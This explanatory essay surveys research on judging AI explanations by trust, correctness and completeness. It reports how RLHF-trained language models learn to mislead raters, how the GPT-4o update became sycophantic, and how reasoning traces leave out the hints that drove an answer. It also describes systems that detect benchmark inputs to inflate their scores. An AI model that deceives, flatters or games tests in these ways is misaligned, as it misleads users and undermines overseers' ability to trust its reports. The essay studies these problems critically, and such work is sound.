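People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. This seems to conflict with Fan and colleagues' results, in which people who used their own knowledge resisted wrong answers. But participants in the headline study rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so the explanation may have made some of them feel well informed.

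### How good practice can help a deceiver

In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) argue that the social science findings Miller collected on good explanations can also help someone who wants to mislead. People prefer explanations that are selective, compare the outcome with an alternative, leave out probabilities and sound like conversation, and a deceiver can exploit each of these preferences. For example, people who expect an explanation to be selective won't be suspicious when it omits something important, and a deceiver can use their liking for comparisons by choosing a flattering one.

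Masters and colleagues tested deceptive explanations with 50 people who chose between routes on a map that showed how long each would take. An AI then recommended a route, usually a longer one, and people could change their minds. The researchers compare this to a shop owner who pays for a navigation system to send drivers past the shop. One version of the AI compared its route only with slower ones. Another gave a long, truthful account of how route planning works but didn't explain why this route was better. A third talked about formulas, and a fourth flattered the user.

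Of the 50 people, 44 changed their choice at least once. The selective comparison and the long account each succeeded more than 43% of the time, while the formulas and the flattery succeeded 15% and 18% of the time. At the end, participants could choose one of these systems for their own car, or none. The long account was chosen by 40%, the selective comparison by 38%, and no system by only 12%. Most people therefore preferred one of the two versions that had misled them most often, and a developer who relied on user preference would have picked the same two.

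Masters and colleagues then tried a version that still made a bad recommendation but listed the routes in a table, ranked by speed. It changed people's minds only 10.7% of the time. The difference may be partly because the table made it easy to see that other routes were faster. The stakes were also low, since nobody had to drive the longer route. Still, the long account contained no false statements, which suggests that deception doesn't require them.

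### Tasks that users cannot check

People in the route experiment could compare the times, but Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, studied predictions that users can hardly check. Their 162 participants judged whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. They made a first choice, saw a prediction from a system called SAL3, and could then change their answer. SAL3 was a random generator, and the researchers picked cases so that it was right exactly half the time.

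One group in the experiment saw explanations and the other did not. In one example, SAL3 predicted a low risk of stroke "because" 86.36% of similar people in the records were also at low risk. The percentage was real, but the explanation did not mention that it might be based on only a few people. If fewer than 60% of similar cases supported the prediction, the program instead listed details that would supposedly have changed the result. The program did not invent any data, but the explanations gave a false account of how SAL3 made its predictions, since it had not used any of the details in them.

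When SAL3 disagreed with people's first choice, the odds that they switched to its answer were about 2.2 times as high with explanations as without. The odds of reporting higher trust were about 2.7 times as high. People who saw explanations were also more confident in their final answers. The estimates are imprecise, and the true increase in the odds of switching could plausibly be from 4% to more than fourfold.

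Nobody tested the correct explanation, that SAL3 picked its answers at random, but it would probably have scored worst for trust.

Sadeghi and colleagues stress that misleading explanations can result from using simple models to explain the predictions of complex ones, not only from unethical engineers. They designed their own program to justify whatever SAL3 predicted, so it is not a clear example of an honest mistake. But an engineer who tested several explanation methods and kept the one that users found most convincing could end up with something similar without meaning to deceive anyone.

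### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove in *The Bouncer Problem* that a person with no access to the system itself cannot expose a deception by examining a single explanation. They compare the system to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their skin colour but blames their white shoes. The person can confirm that their shoes are white and that the bouncer refused them, but cannot tell from this whether he refuses everyone with white shoes.

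A dishonest lender can do the same thing in two steps. It first decides using any details it wants, including prohibited ones. It then finds a rule that uses only permitted details and happens to give the same decision for this applicant, and presents that rule as its explanation. It can use a different rule for the next applicant.

There is always a rule that uses only permitted details and matches the lender's decision. Every rule that uses only those details either accepts this applicant or refuses her, and each rule that refuses her has an opposite that accepts her. Exactly half of the rules therefore match the decision, whatever it was. Some of these would sound absurd, but the lender needs only one that sounds reasonable.

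Suppose two applicants have the same debts, income, payment record and every other permitted detail, but the lender accepts one and refuses the other. No rule based only on permitted details could produce both decisions, so the lender must have used something else, which neither decision would reveal alone. In the published version of their paper, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) call this an incoherent pair and prove that at least one must exist whenever a system's decisions depend on prohibited details.

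A system that uses prohibited details can be hard to catch. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on German bank records to predict whether clients were a credit risk. They treated four details as prohibited: employment, sex/marital status, age, and being a foreigner. They then replaced these details in real clients' records with those of other clients and checked whether the prediction changed. It changed in only 4.25% of cases when they replaced all four, and in 0.27% when they replaced only sex/marital status. They estimate that someone would need to test 160 pairs of original and altered records to be 99% confident of catching a system by changing all four details, and 2,555 pairs by changing sex/marital status alone.

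A refused applicant cannot apply for the same loan 160 times with different personal details, and the lender could block anyone who tried. Applicants could pool their letters, but they would have to share private information, and few applicants would match closely enough. A regulator with direct access to the software could run the tests much more easily. The proof is therefore about what outsiders can learn and doesn't rule out exposing a lie by other means.

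The test for incoherent pairs is also unaffected by how convincing the explanations are. It compares decisions, so a dishonest lender gains nothing by writing a more reassuring letter. A trust score depends on one applicant's reaction to one letter, where the lie is impossible to detect.

### If most systems are honest

One might reply that most developers are not trying to deceive users, so these experiments describe unusual cases and trust might still be a reasonable guide to the quality of explanations on average. When lenders are honest, a clear and correct letter may well earn more trust than a confusing one. The easy questions in Fan and colleagues' study also show that users are not helpless.

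This defence of using trust to compare explanations is fair when nobody has a reason to mislead and users can check what they read. It is weaker when the measure is meant to find bad systems. Suppose 90 of 100 lenders are honest and 10 are hiding their use of a prohibited detail. A regulator does not inspect any lender whose explanations score above 5 for trust. Half of the honest lenders avoid inspection, but so do 8 of the 10 dishonest ones, because they have worked to make their letters seem trustworthy.

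| | Honest | Dishonest | Share dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed without inspection | 45 | 8 | 15% |
| Inspected | 45 | 2 | 4% |

The regulator would catch more dishonest lenders by inspecting 47 at random, between four and five on average. Trust could still rise with explanation quality among the 90 honest lenders, but a regulator using the score would look away from the dishonest ones it most needed to find.

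Explanations can also mislead people when nobody intends them to. Le Merrer and Trédan cite research by Andreou and colleagues, who found that Facebook's explanations of why people saw particular advertisements were incomplete and sometimes misleading. A language model might learn to give misleading explanations if its training rewards whatever people approve of.

Explanations that expose deception can score badly if they are judged by how much they increase trust in the AI. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice without telling them that it was pursuing a harmful hidden aim. Some saw an interface that pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics and explained what it might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs moved 78% less in the direction the chatbot was pushing, and they rated the chatbot as less reliable and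 less well-intentioned.

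## Explanations from language models trained on human approval

A language model can learn to give convincing but misleading explanations even if nobody wants it to. Developers train many chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This training makes a model produce more of whatever people rated highly.

### How approval becomes a target

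In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. Developers then train a reward model to predict these judgments, because asking people about every answer would cost too much, and adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. This also shapes explanations, since chatbots usually give reasons along with an answer and people rate the two together.

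In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three scores for an answer: the one careful experts would give with no time limit, the one ordinary raters give when they have little time, and the reward model's prediction of the raters' score. Developers care about the experts' score, but training directly raises only the reward model's prediction. If confident or long answers impress raters, the reward model will score such answers highly too.

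Ratings can also depend on whether an answer agrees with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a study by Sharma and colleagues of ratings from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made models more agreeable but less truthful. Some ratings may not express a real preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

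Training can turn a mild preference among raters into something a model does nearly every time. Suppose a lender uses a language model to write refusal letters and asks raters to choose the better of two. One letter truthfully blames the applicant's postcode, and the other falsely blames her debts. The raters can't see how the lender's system decided, and 60% of them prefer the letter about debts because it sounds more reasonable. A typical reward model would represent this as a difference in reward of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. Developers usually also penalise the language model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the training is aiming for:

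odds of the false letter after training = odds before training × e^(0.41/β)

Suppose the model wrote both letters equally often at first. With a strong penalty (β = 1), it writes the false letter 60% of the time after training, in line with the raters' preference. A weak penalty (β = 0.1) raises that to 98%, so almost every applicant gets a false reason, even though the raters gave their honest opinions and the lender only wanted good letters.

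### An early experiment and its critics

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a small language model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. People recruited online had the story in front of them and three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote computer programs, and students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers.

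| Task | What training rewarded | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Predicted ratings of arguments about such stories | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Predicted ratings of chatbot answers in general | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming reward imitated how the students judged programs, which was mostly by trying a few simple tests, instead of using a rating. In all three cases, people approved of more answers after training, although the answers were hardly more likely to be right. People spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain their extra mistakes.

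Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws, such as starting in favour of one option and ending in favour of the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and the evidence the model invented was more convincing. Its faulty programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the tests the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded right answers instead of approval, the trained models misled people far less.

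Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, after finding what they regard as major bugs in the code. During training, the model received only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of each story, out of about 5,000 on average, so it usually could not find the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only reward arguments for how they sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran this training, the model learned to choose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

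They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. This time its answers became more accurate as its reward rose. But they tried this in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human judges. When they cut the stories short again in the new set-up, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text cannot fully explain the different result. They also thought shortened text was unlikely to explain most of the effect in the programming task.

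Wen and colleagues replied that shortening texts is common in practice, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real raters often have no time to check a long document. That situation is reasonable to study, but the original paper did not mention it. The rise of 24 percentage points is therefore a poor estimate of how ordinary RLHF affects answers that raters can check.

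It may be more relevant to explanations of how a system reached its output. A reward model that has never seen the story, much like a rater who cannot see what drove a decision, can judge only how good the reasons sound. A developer could fix the story task by supplying the full text, but someone rating a refusal letter has no equivalent document to consult unless the developer has already worked out why the system refused.

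### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

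OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, and for answers that users like. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

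OpenAI's tests before the launch did not catch the problem. It gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the model. The results were good, but a model trained to please users is likely to do well on a test of whether users are pleased. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It now says it will block a launch over such concerns even when user tests look good.

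The episode is weaker evidence about explanations than about flattery. OpenAI changed several things at once, did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the new reward, and did not say whether the model's explanations had become less correct. But people who like being told they are right will probably also like an explanation of why they are right, and their ratings would not measure whether the explanation was true.

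### Wrong answers and false accounts

An explanation may support a wrong answer, or it may inaccurately describe how the model reached its answer. People often confuse these two faults. Participants in Wen and colleagues' experiment encountered the first when they read arguments for a wrong option or a faulty program. Wen and colleagues did not test whether those arguments accurately described how the model reached its answer.

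*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an example of the second fault. Researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which an intermediate value of 0.8 led to 4. The researchers traced the model's internal process and found that it had started from the hint and chosen 0.8 to reach 4. The written calculation would be a false account of how the model got its answer even if 4 were correct.

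An explanation can also be correct when the answer is wrong. For example, a model might misread a payslip, arrive at the wrong income, and report exactly how it read the figures. That explanation helps a loan officer find the mistake.

### What reasoning traces leave out

Many language models now write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers have tested whether it is one. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added features to prompts to push models towards particular answers. The models gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers they were pushed towards but, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) notes, did not acknowledge the influence.

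Later studies have turned this into a standard test. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version, which uses only questions that a model gets right without help. The researchers add a hint that suggests a wrong answer, and another language model reads the trace to see whether it acknowledges the hint. The score is then:

score = cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and acknowledges the hint ÷ all cases where it switches to the hinted answer

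For example, if a model switches to the hinted answer on 80 questions and acknowledges the hint on 20 of them, its score is 25%. Using wrong hints helps show that the hint caused the answer, since the model would otherwise have been right. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave hints to models trained to reason before answering. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* puts the rate for such models below 20%. These figures depend on which models and hints are included, so they don't measure how honest models are in general. A reasoning trace that leaves out a hint may also be incomplete rather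 than false, if the steps it reports contributed to the answer.

Research from 2026 suggests that the faithfulness of a reasoning trace depends on how much the model needs it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when a model could not do the task without them. But it also cites work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model goes on writing long after it has settled on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) similarly reports that answers depended more on the trace when problems required more computation and when developers had trained the model to reason. Larger models without that training often answered without relying on the trace.

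Most of this evidence comes from artificial tests, and planted hints may not be typical of what influences a model in everyday use. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for odd behaviour in response to ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In 26 of 30 attempts, one model misstated the range of numbers a piece of code would produce. The code had inputs named "max" and "min", which did not mean what their names suggested. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

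That model did not write a trace. When Karvonen and colleagues applied the method to models that did, they found many cases where the trace did not make the cause easy to predict, including some where the trace was unfaithful. They give examples but don't report how often this happens. None of these studies shows that training on approval makes traces unfaithful. A model could leave out a hint because nothing in its training rewarded mentioning it.

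### What users make of traces and arguments

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how people use these explanations when they can't easily check the answer. They gave people who had finished high school eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. For each problem, participants saw an answer from DeepSeek-R1 and judged whether it was right. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

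The study had five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers. The other four each saw the answers and one kind of explanation: the model's full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides. A different model wrote the arguments after seeing the answer. Everyone who saw an explanation also said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

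| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | not asked |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

One-sided arguments made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while arguments on both sides made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But the groups were small, and Palod and colleagues ran significance tests only against the group that saw both sides. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided argument as with arguments on both sides (p = .017). People who saw both sides did not differ significantly from those who saw no explanation in how often they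 accepted wrong answers, but they judged answers more accurately overall (p = .032).

Palod and colleagues did not test whether the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% with one-sided arguments was statistically significant. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, the margin of error on that difference is around 14 percentage points, so the rise could easily be chance. Their figures also give little support for their conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. People who saw a full trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones.

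The results for helpfulness are more solid. People were asked whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes most often to the one-sided arguments, which came from a model that had not produced the answer and had no access to how it was produced. They said yes least often to the traces, which came from the model's own attempt at the problem. Compared with the two-sided arguments, the one-sided ones did significantly better, and the traces and summaries did significantly worse. The full traces were long and rambling, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the summaries had the same 250-word limit as the one-sided arguments and still scored lower. If a developer used these ratings as a reward, training would favour the explanations with the least connection to how the model got its answer.

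People also judged answers less accurately when they found a trace helpful (55.8%) than when they did not (66.7%). They accepted 86.7% of the answers that came with a helpful trace and 35.6% of the others. This gap in accuracy is untested too, and a rough calculation puts its margin of error at about 13 points. People rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion. The pattern also did not hold for the arguments, as people judged answers more accurately when they found the arguments helpful.

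The choice of measure also affects which explanations look harmful. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By this measure, people did worst with no explanation at all. They accepted 110 answers, of which 52 (47.3%) were wrong, compared with 58 of 132 (43.9%) for people who saw one-sided arguments. But the group without explanations accepted fewer wrong answers in total. A doctor wondering whether to believe a diagnosis she has just accepted would care about the proportion, while a hospital worried about how many wrong diagnoses its doctors accept would care about the count.

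### Sources and contradictions

Showing people arguments on both sides is one way to make them more critical. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested two other ways with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it included links to sources. They planned the experiment after watching 16 people use ChatGPT. Those people looked for sources and became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself.

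Explanations made people more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by a smaller amount and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People rated answers as better justified when they came with either explanations or sources, and felt more confident after seeing either. A researcher could not have learned from those ratings that explanations, unlike sources, made people more likely to accept mistakes.

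People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This result is less certain than the one for sources, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves and the researchers used contradictions that had arisen naturally. If it holds up, training on approval could remove a useful warning, because arguments for wrong answers became more consistent after training in Wen and colleagues' story task.

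*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined hundreds of thousands of exchanges between people and chatbots. Among chatbot answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and received a reply from the user, 31.9% referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a written web address. The true share with sources is probably higher, because the saved conversations did not always preserve links. An appeal to "research" may impress a rater without giving anyone a way to check it, and a real link can lead to a page that does not support the claim.

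### Rewarding good decisions instead

Developers could avoid some of these problems by rewarding models according to the decisions people make with their explanations. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on the task of telling whether a person or an AI wrote a short text. They first showed 2,452 volunteers texts with tips from leading language models on what to look for. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. The tips tended to list signs of a human author whoever or whatever had written the text, and people recognised just 41.2% of the AI texts.

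The researchers used these decisions to train a model that predicts how likely people are to decide correctly after reading a given tip. They trained a language model to write tips that scored well on this prediction. In a new experiment, people who saw its tips were right an estimated 63.8% of the time, at least 8 percentage points better than with any of the alternatives, including tips from a model trained on people's preferences. In a similar test with political speeches, where people had to identify the speaker's party, the tips raised accuracy to 61.7%.

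These are useful gains, though people still made many mistakes. The predicted decisions are also only a proxy for people's real ones, and a model could learn to exploit errors in the predictions. Given two tips for the same text, Shu and colleagues' prediction model picked the one that had helped people more only 64.1% of the time. The method also requires researchers to know the right answers in advance, and it rewards useful explanations whether or not they are correct. If a language model recognised AI texts by their punctuation but its explanation pointed to the vocabulary, it would still earn the full reward as long as the vocabulary led people to the right answer.

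## Correctness and completeness

Researchers can test an explanation against the system it describes instead of asking or watching users. Most such tests aim to measure correctness or completeness. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) lists both among twelve properties that make up explanation quality.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
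| Correctness | The explanation is true to the model |
| Completeness | It covers enough of what the model does |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Contrastivity | It shows why the model gave this output and not another |
| Covariate complexity | It uses concepts that people understand |
| Compactness | It is short |
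| Composition | It has a clear format and structure |
| Confidence | It gives accurate information about certainty |
| Context | It suits the user's needs |
| Coherence | It fits what people already know and believe |
| Controllability | The user can question or correct it |

Coherence is another name for plausibility. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced a way of explaining AI models, and a third of them evaluated their method only with examples that looked reasonable. More than half used a numerical measure, but papers that measured just one of the twelve properties often chose coherence. A numerical score may therefore measure only how reasonable an explanation seems.

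### An approved loan

Suppose a lender's model compares each applicant with a typical one and approves anyone who scores at least 1 point higher. One applicant scores 2.0 points higher, with her income contributing +1.2, her debt −0.5 and her postcode +1.3. The absolute values of these contributions total 3.0.

Because this model only adds up contributions, both properties are easy to calculate:

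completeness = total size of the true contributions of the inputs named ÷ total size of all true contributions

error = total difference between the stated and true contributions of the inputs named

| Explanation | Income | Debt | Postcode | Completeness | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full and true | +1.2 | −0.5 | +1.3 | 100% | 0 |
| Income only | +1.2 | not named | not named | 40% | 0 |
| Postcode's share credited to income | +2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 100% | 2.6 |

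A lender that wants to hide its use of postcodes could send the explanation that names only income. Everything in it is true, so it would pass a test of correctness, and only a test of completeness would reveal that 60% is missing. The explanation that credits postcode's share to income covers all three inputs but gives a false account of two of them. It would pass if completeness were the only test, so an evaluation needs to test both.

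The explanation "we approved you because of your income" suggests that nothing else mattered much, so it can fairly be read as false if other factors did. A tool that reports only a weight of +1.2 for income doesn't suggest this, and a test that checks only the stated weights will not detect the omitted factors.

In a similar example from Nauta and colleagues, an explanation that highlights one relevant pixel of a picture may be correct but is probably incomplete, while one that highlights the whole picture leaves nothing out but probably gives many pixels the wrong weight. They also distinguish explanations that cover enough to account for the output from those that describe all of the model's internal workings. The table's first explanation accounts for the output but does not describe how the lender's model turns a postcode into +1.3.

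*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) uses "completeness" differently. It calls an explanation more complete when the explanation lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. It also defines the goal of completeness as describing accurately how the system operates, so its use of the term includes correctness.

In mathematical work on feature attribution, completeness often means only that the contributions add up. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) states the condition as:

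sum of the stated contributions = F(x) − F(x′)

Here F(x) is the model's output for the case being explained, and F(x′) is its output for a baseline, such as a black image or a typical applicant. For the approved loan, F(x) − F(x′) = 2.0. The false explanation meets this condition, because 2.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 2.0. A developer could therefore truthfully call an explanation "complete" even though it hides the postcode.

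### Agreement with a simpler model

When a tool explains a complicated model with a simple stand-in, such as a short list of rules, researchers can run both models on the same cases and count how often they agree:

agreement = cases where both models give the same output ÷ all cases

The explaining model's outputs have to be compared with the original model's outputs, not with the right answers. If each model is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases but they make their mistakes in different cases, they agree in only 60%.

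Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading bail rules show why fidelity, the agreement between an explanation's predictions and the model's, is not a measure of correctness. Nauta and colleagues warn that some researchers present it as one.

Models can also agree for different reasons without anyone intending to mislead. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examined cases from 20 datasets where two models made the same prediction. In 76.8% of these cases, the models' three most important inputs differed, and in 8.0% they had none in common. Sometimes a person's sex was among the top three for one model but not for the other. An auditor who studied a stand-in model could therefore be wrong about whether the original model discriminates.

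### Removing the inputs an explanation names

A more direct test is to remove the inputs that an explanation calls important and see what happens to the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two such measures for models that classify text. Both use the model's confidence in its original answer:

comprehensiveness = confidence with the full text − confidence without the named words

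sufficiency = confidence with the full text − confidence with only the named words

If the model's answer depended on the named words, removing them should lower its confidence a lot, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. Keeping only those words should lower its confidence very little, so a low sufficiency score is good.

The same calculations work for the loan, with the score in place of confidence and a typical applicant's value in place of each "removed" input.

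| Inputs named | Completeness | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40% | 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 | 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 |
| Income and postcode | 83% | 2.0 − (−0.5) = 2.5 | 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| All three | 100% | 2.0 − 0 = 2.0 | 2.0 − 2.0 = 0 |

The explanation that omits the debt scores higher on both trust and reliance than the complete one. Both scores rise when an explanation names inputs that support the output, and the debt counted against the output. A developer who chose explanations by these scores would tend to leave out such opposing inputs.

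Some researchers use a simpler version that checks only whether the decision changes. The income-only explanation gets a perfect score on this test, even though it covers only 40% of the contributions. With only her income, the applicant would score 1.2 and still get the loan. Without it, she would score 0.8 and the lender would refuse her.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also depend only on which inputs an explanation names, not on their weights. The explanation that assigns postcode's share to income names all three inputs, so it scores the same as the true one. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by removing inputs one at a time, starting with the one each explanation ranks highest.

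| Inputs removed | Score, true ranking (postcode, income, debt) | Score, false ranking (income, debt, postcode) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top one | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Top two | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Over the three removals, the score averages 1.9 points below its starting value with the true ranking and 1.3 points below it with the false ranking. DeYoung and colleagues run a similar test on text. They remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, average the drops in confidence, and compare the result with removing words at random.

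Researchers can also remove a single input and compare the effect with the weight the explanation gives that input. Removing income lowers the applicant's score by 1.2, not the stated 2.5, so the explanation is false. But this test works well only when inputs act separately. If a model approves anyone with either a high income or large savings, removing either one from a person who has both changes nothing, so each would seem irrelevant.

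### Unnatural inputs and inflated scores

Removing part of an input can leave something unlike anything the model normally receives. For example, nobody writes a film review with a tenth of its words missing, and replacing a surgeon's income with a typical one creates an unusual applicant. If the output then changes, the removed part may have mattered, or the model may just be reacting to an unusual input.

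One remedy is to retrain the model on inputs with the same parts removed, so that such inputs no longer differ from its training data. But this tests a new model instead of the one that needed explaining. Other researchers fill the gaps with realistic content, which keeps the original model but makes the result depend on what they fill in.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how easily a developer could exploit the problem. They wrapped a text classifier in a program that detects whether its input is a whole film review, only the words highlighted by an explanation, or the review with those words removed. The program passes whole reviews to the classifier as usual. When the highlighted words are missing, it outputs almost no confidence in the original answer, which makes those words look essential.

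Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on attention (the weights a model gives to words internally). The classifier's performance on whole reviews stayed the same, and its predictions and explanations generally did too. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that the best genuine method achieved without the trick.

The wrapped classifier differs from the original only in how it treats fragments that nobody would submit. This weakens the argument that it is a different model and that the new scores describe it correctly. Similarly, some diesel cars ran cleaner only when their software detected an emissions test, so their test results did not show that they were clean in normal use.

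### Artificial data with a known cause

Researchers don't need to remove anything if they already know what drives the output. To know this, they can apply an explanation tool to a model simple enough to read, or create data in which only one feature can separate the classes. Nauta and colleagues describe artificial pictures of flowers that differ in the colour of one area, so a correct explanation should highlight that area.

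If E is the set of inputs an explanation names and T is the set of true causes, the overlap gives a score for each property:

correctness = inputs in both E and T ÷ inputs in E

completeness = inputs in both E and T ÷ inputs in T

For the approved loan, the income-only explanation scores 1 for correctness and 1/3 for completeness. A popular alternative divides the number of true causes named by the total number of inputs that are named, true causes, or both, but this doesn't distinguish incorrect explanations from incomplete ones. An explanation that names one of three true causes scores 1/3, and so does one that names all three along with six irrelevant inputs.

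The method works only if the model has learned the intended rule. Near-perfect accuracy suggests that it has, though it could have found a shortcut the researchers overlooked. In their experiment on how correctness affects users, Baer and colleagues removed this doubt by writing the "AI's" rule themselves. The greater difficulty is that the true cause of a model's output is rarely known outside such tests. A tool that correctly highlights artificial flowers in a test may still fail on a bank's model.

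Researchers can rule out some explanations without knowing the true cause. Nauta and colleagues describe a check in which Adebayo and colleagues scramble a model's internal settings and see whether its explanations change. An explanation that stays the same cannot reflect what the model learned, though one that changes may still be wrong. Some explanations that highlighted parts of photos mostly traced the outlines of objects, which look much the same whatever a model has learned.

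Words or sentences that people have marked as important are a poor substitute for a known cause, because they show what would convince a person. In DeYoung and colleagues' results for film reviews, for example, attention-based explanations matched people's markings more closely than LIME's did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is a perfect match), but LIME's scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129).

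### When automatic scores and human ratings disagree

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) tested whether people like the explanations that score well on automatic measures. They used a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions from Wikipedia articles and pick out the sentences that support each answer. The leaderboard compares these sentences with ones that people had marked. Seventy-five people rated the output of ten real systems and five artificial ones, with five people per system.

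Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5. The correlation between the leaderboard's main score and the ratings also weakened over time, from moderately positive to low and in some cases negative. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, since developers had been competing to raise that score.

Both findings are less certain than they sound. Schuff and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which tends to give lower values than the more common Pearson correlation. For normally distributed data, a τ of 0.5 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.7. The correlation for any one period also rests on very few data points, because there were only ten real systems. Hsia and colleagues' experiment is much clearer evidence that a score can lose its meaning once someone tries to raise it.

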